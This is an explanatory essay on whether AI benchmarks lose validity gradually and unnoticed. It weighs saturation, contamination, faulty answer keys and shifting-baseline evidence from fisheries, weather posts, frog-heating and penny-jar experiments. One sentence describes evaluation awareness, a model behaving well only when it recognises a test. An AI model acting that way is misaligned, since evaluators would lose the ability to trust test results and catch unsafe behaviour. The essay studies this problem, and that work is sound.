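# Do AI tests lose their validity unnoticed? The shifting-baseline and boiling-frog explanations examined

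## What the claim says and how a test can lose validity

AI developers, researchers and governments judge language models (programs such as ChatGPT that write text and computer code) largely by testing them. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks measure a skill such as programming or mathematics. Safety benchmarks test for problems, such as whether a model writes abuse or could help someone build a weapon. Companies report the scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to compare products. Benchmarks have also begun to appear in law. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues point out in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for sorting models by systemic risk.

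A benchmark stays the same while the models that take it improve. Suppose a software company uses a hundred programming problems to decide which model to buy. In the first year, one candidate solves 50 of the problems and another solves 67, so the company has a fair reason to prefer the second. Three years later, the candidates solve 98 and 99. The problems are the same and the scoring is still correct. The company still buys whichever model scores highest, although a lead of one problem is little reason to prefer it. The score stopped justifying the purchase gradually over those three years, and no single day stood out as the point when it happened.

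Environmental scientists have an explanation for why people miss slow losses of this sort. It comes in three versions, which writers often run together.

### Three borrowed ideas

A shifting baseline is a reference point that moves because each new cohort takes the conditions it first met as normal. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly popularized the idea in 1995, when he described experts who measured the decline of fish stocks from the start of their own careers. People who remember the earlier state can still recognize the change, but the group loses that knowledge as they retire. In AI testing, a new cohort might be engineers who joined a company last year and have never seen a score below 90 on its coding test.

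Creeping normality is the acceptance of a large change because it came in small steps. It can happen to a group even if its members were present throughout. Jared Diamond used the term in his 2005 book *Collapse*. He had earlier suggested that Easter Island's forest vanished over decades, too slowly for the inhabitants to see a crisis. A testing team might likewise watch a score rise from 70 to 80 to 90 without ever feeling that the latest release was the time to replace the test.

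According to the boiling-frog claim, people fail to notice or resist a gradual change that they would notice or resist if it were sudden. Evidence for the claim therefore has to compare a gradual change with a sudden one of the same size. An example of people overlooking a slow change is not enough, because they might have overlooked a fast one as well.

The three explanations predict different evidence. If baselines shift between cohorts, veterans and newcomers should disagree about whether a test is still valid. Under creeping normality, they could all agree and be wrong. If the boiling-frog claim holds, people should notice a problem when scores jump from 50 to 98 in one release, even though they missed it when scores climbed slowly.

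### Validity belongs to a use

Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a test score. The definition comes from educational and psychological testing, where the professional standards tie validity to the proposed use of a test. According to a summary of those standards by the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS, 2015), testers need validity evidence for "each and every use". Some measurement theorists, including Denny Borsboom, instead treat validity as a property of the test itself. The use-based view fits the software company better, since its test problems never changed and its conclusion still became invalid.

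Most conclusions concern a construct, the ability or tendency that a test is meant to measure, such as coding skill or harmlessness. Nobody can observe a construct directly. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. That result is reasonable evidence that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra questions. The same result is much weaker evidence of human-level mathematical reasoning, a construct that includes much more than competition problems.

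A test can therefore become invalid for one purpose and stay valid for another. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), for example, tests knowledge about Taiwan with questions chosen so that the models available on 24 August 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on its public board had scored above that range, with a top score of 91.6%. (Another 57 scored below it, but low scores from weak models don't show whether the test has become too easy.) By then the set was out of date as a sample of questions at the edge of what current models could do, but it still ranked models, with scores spread over 91 points.

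### Five ways to lose it

Better models can undermine a test in at least five ways. Scores can reach the ceiling, answers can leak into the training data, and faulty questions can come to cause most of the remaining errors. Models can also change so much that the test covers the wrong thing, or they can recognise it as a test.

The ceiling is the easiest to quantify. In the Rasch model, the simplest model of how test-takers respond to test items, the chance *p* of passing an item depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter on test design from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the information that one item carries about ability as *p*(1 − *p*). An item with a 50% pass rate carries 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the maximum. An item with a 98% pass rate carries 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, about a thirteenth as much. Information adds up across items, so we can calculate how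 many problems the software company would need at each pass rate to get as much information as its original hundred provided.

| Pass rate | Information per item | Items needed to match 100 items at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.1600 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.0900 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 1,276 |

As the pass rate rises from 50% to 80%, the test loses about a third of its information, which a user could easily dismiss. It loses most of the rest between 80% and 98%. Under the same model, the difference in ability between a system that passes 98% of items and one that passes 99% is as large as the difference between systems that pass 50% and 67%. A difference in ability that once changed the score by 17 percentage points therefore now changes it by one.

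The formula is symmetrical, so an item that only 2% of attempts pass carries just as little information. As models improve, a very hard test therefore becomes more informative before it becomes less so. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) generalizes this in a model where an item separates the leading systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability. The model treats a score as true quality plus systematic bias plus random noise. The noise grows as the benchmark's validity falls, and halving the validity quadruples the variance of the noise. A high score can therefore mean less than it used to even if it was computed correctly. "Validity" here is closer to precision, which is narrower than support for a conclusion, and the paper proposes a mechanism without measuring how fast validity decays. Still, saturation, in which the best models score near the ceiling and a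 benchmark can no longer tell them apart, is common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found it in nearly half of 60 benchmarks.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train on huge collections of text from the web, and a published benchmark can end up in them by accident. The model may then recall an answer it was meant to work out. A test can lose validity this way even when scores are far from the maximum, since a leak could raise a score from 50 to 70 with no gain in skill.

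Faulty questions distort a test's results more as models improve. Suppose four of the company's hundred problems have a wrong answer in the key. An early model that fails half of the 96 sound problems, and all four faulty ones, makes 52 errors, about 8% of them caused by the key. A later model that fails only two sound problems and the four faulty ones makes six errors, and the key causes four of them. A score of 98 would also be odd, because the model must have matched at least two of the wrong answers. Apart from lucky guesses, the most likely way to do that is to have seen them.

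A test can also lose validity because the system it tests has changed. Questions written for a chatbot cover little of what can go wrong once it can run commands on a computer. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a coding assistant that keeps learning after release. Evaluators find before release that it refuses to write malware. But the later learning changes the same internal weights that hold its safety training, and may gradually overwrite that training. The evaluators' finding would then no longer apply. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a separate problem, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test can pass without being safe.

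Several of these problems are hard to tell apart from a test's overall score, which can rise because models gained skill or because answers leaked. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that saturation, outdated content and contamination are nearly impossible to detect from overall scores, and that researchers need each model's response to each question. Developers generate those records every time they run a benchmark but routinely discard them. The loss of these records might by itself explain much of what goes unnoticed, even if human memory plays no part.

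### Four questions for each case

The shifting-baseline explanation includes several claims, and a case can support some of them and refute others. So it helps to ask the same four questions about every case. Did the test lose validity? Was the loss gradual? Who noticed, and how late? Did a shift in the reference point cause the delay?

A test can lose validity only if it was valid to begin with. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and concluded that very few offer a rigorous evaluation of what models can do. If a benchmark never measured reasoning, we don't need a shifting baseline to explain why it fails to measure reasoning today.

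Tests do lose validity gradually. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested how well older results predict later performance on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that keeps adding new problems. The error in predicting the next month's performance more than doubled as the evaluation aged from one month to twelve. The models in that study stayed fixed while the questions changed, so the slow decay had a related but different cause from improving models. When models improve, scores may change in much bigger steps. If one release raises a score from 30 to 90, the change isn't gradual, so neither creeping normality nor the boiling-frog claim applies.

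Detection lag is the time between a test losing validity for some use and its users saying so publicly. It sets an upper limit on how long the loss went unnoticed, since people can know for months before they speak. They can also speak and have no effect. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that by 2023 RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of whether models produce toxic text, could no longer separate several versions of OpenAI's GPT. Although somebody had noticed, the test remained in wide use beyond 2024.

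This is why a claim that tests lose validity "unnoticed" has to say who failed to notice. A developer can read every answer its model gave and may find a leak or an error in the answer key within days. A test-maker often sees only the results that developers choose to share. Regulators depend on both and may be unable to act on what they learn. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a research group on AI testing, warns that governments often cannot update fixed lists of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks go stale. The public hears mostly through the press. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* said that models were starting to ace tests they used to fail, and that those failures had been an implicit argument for releasing them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that many leading models were outgrowing existing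 benchmarks. By then, people who followed the news knew of the problem, even if they had not known earlier.

The last question is the hardest to answer, because a delay has many possible causes. A company may know that its test is no longer valid but keep using it because the scores are worth quoting. It may also keep the test because replacing it would cost money and make new results hard to compare with past ones. To attribute the delay to a moved reference point, we would want evidence that people sincerely thought the test was fine and changed their minds when shown the older record. Few cases have such evidence.

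Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make the closest argument about AI companies. The normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's seals, flight by flight, until *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Barkett and colleagues contend that each AI release without a catastrophe likewise loosens the standard for the next. They concede that the public record fits organisations learning as they go equally as an explanation, and they propose telling the two apart by checking whether companies revise their safety policies after new safety findings or after moves by competitors. The argument remains an analogy until someone does this.

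### Has anyone tested it on evaluators?

No published study seems to have examined whether people who run or rely on AI tests miss a loss of validity because their reference point has moved. The closest research is on how members of the public judge the models themselves.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can reject both as bad. The 1,260,967 votes were cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. "Both are bad" votes made up 17.1% of the total, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters grew harsher over time. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, a difference between cohorts that a shifting baseline predicts. The trend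 remained after controlling for prompt difficulty and changes to the website.

So reference points for AI do move, and quickly, but Arena's voters came to demand more, whereas Pauly's fisheries experts came to accept less. The voters' rising standards hid an improvement. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, even though a typical late model would have been expected to score about 78% against a typical early one. The unchanged pairs served as an anchor, a fixed item kept for comparison, and correcting for the drift on other models' pairs cut the average model's trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

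We can only guess how far this carries over to professional evaluators. Someone whose standards rise with the models might be quicker to call an old test too easy, which would shorten the detection lag. Or they might come to regard 98% as an ordinary score and stop asking what it means. The study cannot show which is more likely, because it did not record which other AI systems the voters had used and cannot separate a higher standard from a closer reading of the answers.

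Experts' judgments may drift less, or at least less consistently in one direction. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers agreed only moderately with their own earlier ratings. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, a shift too small to distinguish from chance, but three weeks is a short time for a baseline to move.

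## Fish stocks and weather: the evidence that people forget slow change

Environmental researchers have studied how people's reference points shift over whole working lives, while the AI studies so far span fifteen months at most. Most of the environmental evidence concerns fishers, farmers and people who talk about the weather, so it can't show how AI evaluators behave. It does show who loses track of slow change, how quickly, and in what circumstances.

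### Pauly's argument

Pauly set out the idea in a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, without a survey or experiment. He argued that his fellow fisheries scientists measure decline from the start of their own careers. By the time the next generation starts work, stocks have fallen further and the mix of species has changed, so each generation measures from a more depleted baseline.

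In this account, a large decline can go unnoticed even if every measurement is correct. If a stock halves during each of three successive careers, each scientist records a 50% loss, but nobody records the total loss of 87.5%. Pauly expected that, as a result, managers would understate the losses from overfishing and set recovery targets too low.

Pauly put much of the blame on how his field treated old evidence. Astronomers have accepted ways of turning sightings of comets, sunspots and exploding stars from thousands of years ago into data, and oceanographers can do the same with sea temperatures from old ships' records. Fisheries scientists had no such methods, so they dismissed old accounts of the sea as anecdotes. One account that Pauly considered as factual as a temperature reading was about a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and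 was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his nets.

If he was right, a profession that keeps its old records and knows how to use them should suffer much less from shifting baselines, even if its members retire often. This matters for AI testing because old scores are usually easy to find.

### What old and young fishers remember

Ten years later the idea was widely accepted, but nobody had tested it with numbers. In 2005 Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Old fishers listed five times as many species as young fishers did as once plentiful and now depleted, and four times as many fishing sites. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs.

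Part of that last gap would appear even if the sea had never changed, because someone who has fished for forty years has had many more days on which to make a best catch. It is hard to explain a factor of 25 that way, though, and in any case the catches show only that the generations had seen different seas. The evidence that baselines shifted is that few of the young fishers realized large fish had ever been common, or that the waters near shore had once been productive, even though people who remembered both still lived in the same communities.

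Fishers in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, gave similar answers. According to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73% of the older fishers who used beach nets recognized that overfishing had depleted one species of shark. Beginners thought the shark was naturally rare there. Some fish that an earlier generation had ignored or used as bait had also become the main catch, so a beginner could have a good day by current standards and see no sign of depletion.

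Interviews like these have an obvious weakness because old people may remember the past as better than it was. In 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues proposed two conditions for a real case of shifting baselines. The environment must actually have changed, and any change that people report must agree with the biological record. Without the second condition, a researcher cannot tell whether young people are unaware of how things used to be or old people are exaggerating the change.

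Papworth and colleagues also distinguished two ways of losing knowledge. In generational amnesia, the process Pauly described, younger people never learn what things were like before. In personal amnesia, people forget what they themselves saw and come to believe that things were always much the same. Personal amnesia is one way creeping normality could arise, since it doesn't require any turnover of people. For an AI test, the first condition would require independent evidence that the test had lost validity, and the second would require a veteran's account of how models used to do on it to match the old scores.

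### Seventy-three studies

The broadest evidence comes from *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024). Soga and Gaston searched for every quantitative study that related people's age or experience to their view of the past environment, and found 73, from 30 countries. Four studies covered two topics each, making 77 measures. The direction was clear in 64 of these. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 (86%), and younger people held it in the other nine.

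| Topic | Measures | Older people higher | Unclear or conflicting | Younger people higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Depletion of natural resources | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 77 | 55 | 13 | 9 |

Chance probably doesn't explain a result this lopsided. But the 86% figure excludes the 13 unclear measures, and including them lowers it to 71%. The share also varies a lot by topic. For resource depletion, which mostly means fishing, older people held the higher baseline in 22 of 23 measures. Soga and Gaston suspect that this is partly publication bias, because fisheries researchers often set out to find a difference between generations and may not have published when they found none. In the climate studies, where this bias was presumably weaker, older people held the higher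 baseline in 24 of 42.

Soga and Gaston used vote counting, which records only the direction of each result, because the studies were too different to combine in any other way. A tiny difference among a few dozen farmers counts as much as a huge one in a large sample, whether or not either is statistically significant. The review therefore cannot show how big the effect usually is. In individual studies, the difference between generations ranged from almost none to very large. In Italy, for example, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest did. The studies were also of middling quality, averaging 2.0 out of 5, and only about half accounted for at least one other factor, such as gender, that might explain a difference between age groups.

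Another problem is that many of the studies asked how much things had changed, which only indirectly measures what people regard as normal. Someone who has farmed for forty years has lived through more change than someone who has farmed for five, and will report more of it. The younger farmer could report less change and still know from parents or books what the valley used to look like.

All the studies questioned people at a single point in time. To show that a community's baseline has moved, researchers would have to return years later and find that the whole community had come to accept less. A single survey can't rule out that each generation notices more as it ages, in which case today's young people will answer like today's old people in thirty years. False memory is also hard to exclude. Soga and Gaston think it had little influence, because nearly all the studies took place where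 the environment was getting worse. That makes it credible that people remember a decline, but it doesn't confirm how much decline they remember, and most of the studies lacked the historical data to check.

For AI evaluation, the largest gap in this evidence is in who took part. Pauly's claim was about scientists, but 60 of the 77 measures come from people such as fishers and farmers, who work from experience and mostly keep no long-run data.

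### Do professionals show it?

In *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, Jones (2021) interviewed 44 managers, wardens, ecologists and volunteers at nature reserves in England. Their work is closer to an evaluator's, since they count birds and help set targets for them. Her main analysis used 18 pairs, each with a more and a less experienced person from the same reserve. The more experienced people had known their reserve for 26 years on average, and the less experienced for seven.

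She asked them about six species. Three had increased, and three had declined for decades across England. One of the declining species, the nightingale, was down 93% since 1967. For each species, the participants estimated how many pairs lived on the reserve now, how many it could hold if managed entirely for that species, and how many the staff should aim for. If baselines had shifted, the two colleagues would agree about the present, but the veteran would give a higher maximum for the declining birds and probably a higher target. Jones found no significant difference on any of the three questions for any of the six species.

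Experience did affect how participants ranked the species by priority, but only for the nuthatch, a bird whose numbers have grown. Veterans gave it a higher priority than newcomers did, possibly because they remembered when it was scarcer. That would be a shifting baseline in an improving system, where newcomers take the abundance for granted.

Eighteen pairs is a very small sample. By a standard calculation, it gives an 80% chance of detecting an average gap only if the gap is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. Jones calculated that she would have needed 119 to 850 pairs, depending on the species, to reliably detect gaps in the maximum as small as those she saw. She estimated that only about 250 pairs existed. She argues that gaps this small would hardly matter in practice. That is reasonable, but her estimates of the gaps come from the same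 18 pairs and are just as uncertain.

The design also cannot show whether colleagues who agree are both right or have both shifted their baselines in the same way. Jones compared their answers with each other and did not have historical counts for each reserve. The question about the maximum was hypothetical. It asked what the land could support, and experienced staff were often uncomfortable answering it. A veteran could therefore remember far more nightingales and still give the same figure as a newcomer.

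Even so, two earlier studies of conservation managers also found little sign of the effect, and Jones did find it elsewhere in her thesis, among members of the public judging changes in garden birds. She suggests that professionals keep their baselines because they train one another, set targets together and can look up national bird counts going back to the 1960s. Pauly's remarks about astronomy would lead us to expect much the same. But this protection depends on somebody having kept records, and one participant told her that "things that we think we will remember are never recorded".

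Professionals can also have good records and not use them. In 2012 the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee, a government advisory body, drew up restoration goals for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* reports that the committee relied on data from the previous ten years, although historical records show vast ecological changes there since the early nineteenth century. This doesn't show that the committee's staff had forgotten the older history. They may have known it and preferred modern data because it was more precise, or because ambitious goals would have been hard to defend. Similarly, if an AI company compares its new model only with last year's, we can't tell from that whether its staff know how earlier models performed.

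### Easter Island

The most famous story of a slow change that nobody stopped is the loss of Easter Island's forest, but there are no witness accounts of it. In *Easter's End*, Diamond (1995) thought that old people could have seen the forest was shrinking by remembering their childhoods, but that the loss was too slow for anyone else to notice.

Diamond gave a second reason in the same passage. Carvers, bureaucrats and chiefs had jobs that depended on felling trees, and they would have overruled anyone who raised the alarm. The two reasons have opposite implications for record-keeping, though they are often told as one story. Better records might have saved the forest if the change was imperceptible, but they would have achieved little if interested parties silenced the people who noticed. Diamond inferred both reasons from the missing trees, which are consistent with either.

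Later research has undermined the story. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo argued that settlers reached the island around 1200, centuries later than previously thought, and that the rats they brought ate the palms' seeds and kept the forest from growing back. In 2024 Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues reported that the DNA of 15 past islanders showed no sign of the population crash that supposedly followed the deforestation in the 1600s. The magazine that had published Diamond's essay later ran a piece titled *The Demise of Easter Island's Eco-Collapse Parable*.

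Everyone agrees that the forest disappeared and that people cut and burned much of it. But if rats did a large share of the damage, even an islander who saw the trend clearly may never have been able to reverse it by leaving the trees alone. Easter Island is a good illustration of the idea of creeping normality, but it provides almost no evidence that creeping normality happens.

### When people stop remarking on the weather

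Much better evidence on change within a lifetime comes from Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many in each county and week mentioned the weather. They compared each week's temperature with the average for the same place and time of year in 1981–1990. Temperatures had changed much more since that decade in some counties and seasons than in others, so they could check whether an unusual week draws fewer comments in a place that has had several such weeks in recent years.

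In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C colder than the old average drew extra posts about the weather when such cold was new, but not in places that had had the same anomaly for more than five years in a row. Comments on unusual heat declined even faster, although that estimate is less precise and holds clearly only for humid places.

From the rate of fading, Moore and colleagues worked out what people were implicitly comparing the weather with. Their baseline for a given year *y* is a weighted average of the temperatures *T* between two and eight years earlier:

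*B*(*y*) = *w*₂*T*(*y* − 2) + *w*₃*T*(*y* − 3) + … + *w*₈*T*(*y* − 8)

The weights *w* add up to 1, and the years from two to four back count most. In the simpler case where all seven years count equally, the baseline lags five years behind on average. If the climate warms steadily by 0.05°C a year, then after the first eight years the current temperature is always 5 × 0.05 = 0.25°C above the baseline. The climate has warmed by 1°C after 20 years and by 4°C after 80, but the gap that people respond to is 0.25°C both times.

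If the same 1°C arrives all at once, people compare the new temperature entirely with the old climate for the first two years, so the gap is the full 1°C. It then shrinks each year and reaches zero in the ninth. Under this model, a sudden change therefore becomes normal too, but only after a short period in which people find it remarkable and might do something about it. With steady warming, there is no such period. When Moore and colleagues applied their weights to high-emissions simulations of this century, about a quarter of the years were cooler than the moving baseline.

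To check whether people stopped commenting because they had adapted, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made those posts more negative even after five to ten years of continuous exposure, so the weather still bothered people though they commented on it less.

The number of posts measures what people think is worth saying, which isn't quite the same as what they notice. A farmer may know that winters have changed but see no reason to mention it again. Moore and colleagues call their result a "boiling frog" effect, but they did not compare gradual warming with a sudden rise of the same size. Laboratory experiments have since made it possible to judge that comparison. Moore and colleagues studied only average temperatures, and they suggest that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires.

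The posts show that the baseline moves within two to eight years. That is much faster than one generation replaces another, so people must be revising their own sense of normal. Such revision could explain a similar change in an AI company whose staff had all stayed, without Pauly's mechanism of generational replacement.

### The same trend drawn two ways

How the record is presented also affects whether people notice a slow change. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 766 people a graph of eighty winters in a fictional town. Half saw the average temperature of each winter, while the other half saw only whether the local lake had frozen. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs so that the trend over time was equally strong in both versions.

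People who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, against 6.6 for people who saw the temperatures. They also thought the temperature had risen more, although only the other group had seen the temperatures. The difference in ratings appeared again with records from five real lakes, where the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

A further experiment suggested a reason. Liu and colleagues asked another group whether the graph contained a point where the pattern suddenly changed. None of the graphs did, because the rate of change was constant. Yet 73% of people shown a lake graph thought they saw a break, compared with 56% of those shown temperatures. People who thought they saw a break rated the impact higher, whichever graph they had. Temperatures scatter from year to year, and a slow drift is easy to mistake for part of the scatter. A lake either freezes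 or it doesn't, so a run of frozen winters followed by a run of ice-free ones looks like two different climates. Liu and colleagues also programmed a statistical model to find the most likely break, and its estimate of the location was less uncertain for the lake data.

Emotion may explain some of the difference, since people can't skate on an unfrozen lake. When the researchers replaced "froze" with "below 29°F" on the same graph, the wording mattered if the trend was weak but made little difference if it was clear. The participants also saw eighty years of data in a two-minute online task, whereas people who live through a change see one winter at a time. The study measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether anyone would act on the graph or whether the impression it made would last.

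In another of the experiments, both graphs raised people's ratings above those of a group that saw no climate data. So a plain record of gradual change was enough to make people take it more seriously, and the yes-or-no version added to that effect. AI tests produce both kinds of result. A benchmark score that goes from 91 to 94 is like the temperature graph, while a safety test that every model used to fail and one has now passed is like the lake graph. If the finding carries over, people should notice trouble sooner with the second kind of result, at least once a model has passed the test.

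### Where the effect should appear

These studies suggest that the effect is more likely to appear in other fields, including AI, when change is slow compared with the time people stay in a job. The change in the Gulf of California took 60 years, long enough for most of the people who had known the earlier sea to stop fishing. AI tests go out of date much faster. The Taiwan benchmark described earlier was out of date as a sample of hard questions within two months, when almost everyone who had seen it new would still have been around. At that pace, generational amnesia would matter only if a company had very high turnover or took on many new staff at once who never looked at the old results. Personal baselines can shift sooner, within a few years for weather and within months for the visitors who rated chatbots on Arena, though those visitors came to expect more.

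Old records should also be missing, or at least unused. Fishers had only memory to go on, while the reserve managers had national counts and showed no clear effect. By that standard, AI developers are fairly well protected, since they publish headline scores and anyone can look up what a model scored three years ago. It is harder to find out why a score rose, because developers seldom keep the question-by-question records that could explain it.

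Finally, no sharp event should interrupt the decline. People are more likely to notice a flood than a slightly warmer spring, and a lake that fails to freeze than a small rise in the average temperature. In AI testing, a sharp event might be a model tripling the previous best score overnight, or a researcher finding the answer key in the training data. Shifting baselines are a plausible explanation when scores rise slowly over several years and the people who chose the test have left. When the same team overlooks a jump from last spring, with the earlier scores still on its own website, it makes more sense to ask what the team stood to gain from keeping the test.

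## The frog and the penny jar: is gradual error noticed less?

Researchers cannot make the same change in climate happen both suddenly and gradually, so the weather posts could not settle the boiling-frog claim. In a laboratory, researchers can control the speed of a change, and the earliest of these experiments used frogs.

### Frogs in warming water

In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz, looking for the location of the soul, heated frogs in water from 17.5°C to 56°C in about ten minutes. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed where it was, while an intact frog tried to get out once the water reached 25°C. Three years later A. Heinzmann reported that intact frogs made no attempt to escape when he heated the water from about 21°C to 37.5°C over 90 minutes, a rate of less than 0.2°C a minute compared with Goltz's 3.8°C. In 1875 Carl Fratscher heated the water even more slowly,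 at about 0.12°C a minute. Two of his frogs stayed in the water for more than two hours and eventually stopped breathing. A third became agitated and tried to escape after he enlarged the flame partway through.

The American biologist William Thompson Sedgwick concluded in 1888 that the results disagreed because the experimenters had heated their frogs at different rates. That probably explains most of the disagreement, but some of Heinzmann's frogs couldn't have left because he had fixed them in place with a hook or string. He left later frogs unrestrained on submerged moss. One of these pulled the front of its body up at 38.5°C, but the heat had already stiffened its hind legs, so it seems to have reacted too late to escape.

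Biologists now reject the story. Douglas Melton of Harvard pointed out in 1995 that a frog dropped into boiling water dies without jumping out, so the story is wrong about sudden heating. The zoologist Victor Hutchison said in 2002 that frogs heated by about 1°C a minute become increasingly active and jump out if they can. But Heinzmann also failed when he heated frogs faster than about 0.3°C a minute, so Hutchison's account doesn't contradict his results.

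In a better test in São Paulo, Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020, *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*) put young bullfrogs in a dry metal container with a half-open lid and warmed it at rates between 0.17°C and 0.87°C a minute. The slowest rate roughly matches Heinzmann's. All 15 fully hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9°C, and the heating rate made no difference to that temperature. This was close to the average of 36.8°C at which other fully hydrated frogs lost the ability to turn themselves over. Of 15 frogs that had first lost a fifth of their body weight in water, eight stayed and died.

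Even the slowest heating in São Paulo was faster than Fratscher's, so his result might still hold at his speed. At the rates Guevara-Molina and colleagues tested, though, healthy frogs left at the same temperature however slowly they were heated. If their reference point had moved with the heat, the slowly warmed frogs would have left at higher temperatures. An AI developer could set a similar fixed limit by deciding in advance to retire a test once any model scores 90, however quickly the scores rise.

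### Signing for the pennies

Among experiments on people, *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) comes closest to the case of an evaluator approving inflated scores. Max Bazerman no longer stands by its findings, so the paper's figures, given below, shouldn't be taken as established. The design is still useful because it tests the boiling-frog claim directly.

In the first study, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies. Each came with somebody's estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. For half of them, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and jumped to $14 in round 11. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in round 11. From then until round 16, both groups judged identical estimates,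 all about 40% too high.

Over those last six rounds, the gradual group approved 52% of the estimates and the sudden group 24%. But approval in the sudden group rose from 3% of its members in round 11 to 37% in round 16, although the estimates stayed at about $14.

It is tempting to conclude that the gradual group didn't notice the error. But participants also had a reason to approve estimates that they knew were false. Approving one earned 4% of its value, and rejecting it earned nothing. A computer checked one approval in ten, at random, and deducted $5 if the estimate was off by more than 10%. The average gain from approving a $14 estimate was therefore

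0.04 × $14 − 0.10 × $5 = $0.56 − $0.50 = $0.06.

Someone who was certain that a $14 estimate was false still gained six cents on average by approving it. Anyone less certain could expect to gain more, because the penalty applied only if the estimate was false. So a participant who cared only about average earnings should have approved every $14 estimate, whatever they thought was in the jar, and we can't infer from their signature what they noticed.

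Both groups faced the same payoff, so it can't explain the gap between them by itself. Most of the sudden group turned down the six cents, perhaps because they disliked the risk of losing $5 or didn't want to sign a false statement. The gradual rise may have kept people from noticing that the estimates were false, or it may have made them less reluctant to sign estimates they knew were false.

The earlier rounds could have helped separate the two, but the paper gives approval rates only from round 11 onwards. Approving a false estimate paid off on average only above $12.50, where the 4% commission exceeds the 50-cent expected penalty. A participant who noticed the false estimates and wanted the money would have rejected those in rounds 4 to 7, which were too low to be worth the risk, and approved again from round 8, while one who noticed nothing would have approved throughout.

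The rise in the gradual group's approval rate between rounds 11 and 12 fits poorly with a simple failure to notice. The rate went from 26% to 61%, although the estimate only changed from $14.02 to $14.01. For that group, round 11 was another step of about 40 cents, so people who had missed the earlier steps had no obvious reason to reject this one and then change their minds. Gino and Bazerman suggested that participants may have rewarded small transgressions, or that repetition made them less sensitive.

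### What the other three studies added

The later studies changed what participants did or how they earned money.

| Study | What approvers earned | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% commission, with a possible $5 penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (rounds 11 and 12 only) | Same as Study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | Same as Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
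| 3, without incentives | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | $1 for each correct judgment | 19% | 3% |

In Study 2, 74 people approved estimates for twelve rounds and then made four of their own, which earned money only if they were within 10% of the truth. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the sudden group's $10.23, so the gradual rise had apparently shifted people's beliefs, but not far enough to explain their approvals. A $14 estimate is within 10% of the truth only if the jar holds at least $12.73. If the gradual group's estimates followed a normal distribution, only about one person in nine would have thought it held that much, yet the group had just approved 43% of the $14 estimates. On those figures, many of the people who approved $14 estimates probably didn't believe the estimates were within 10% of the truth.

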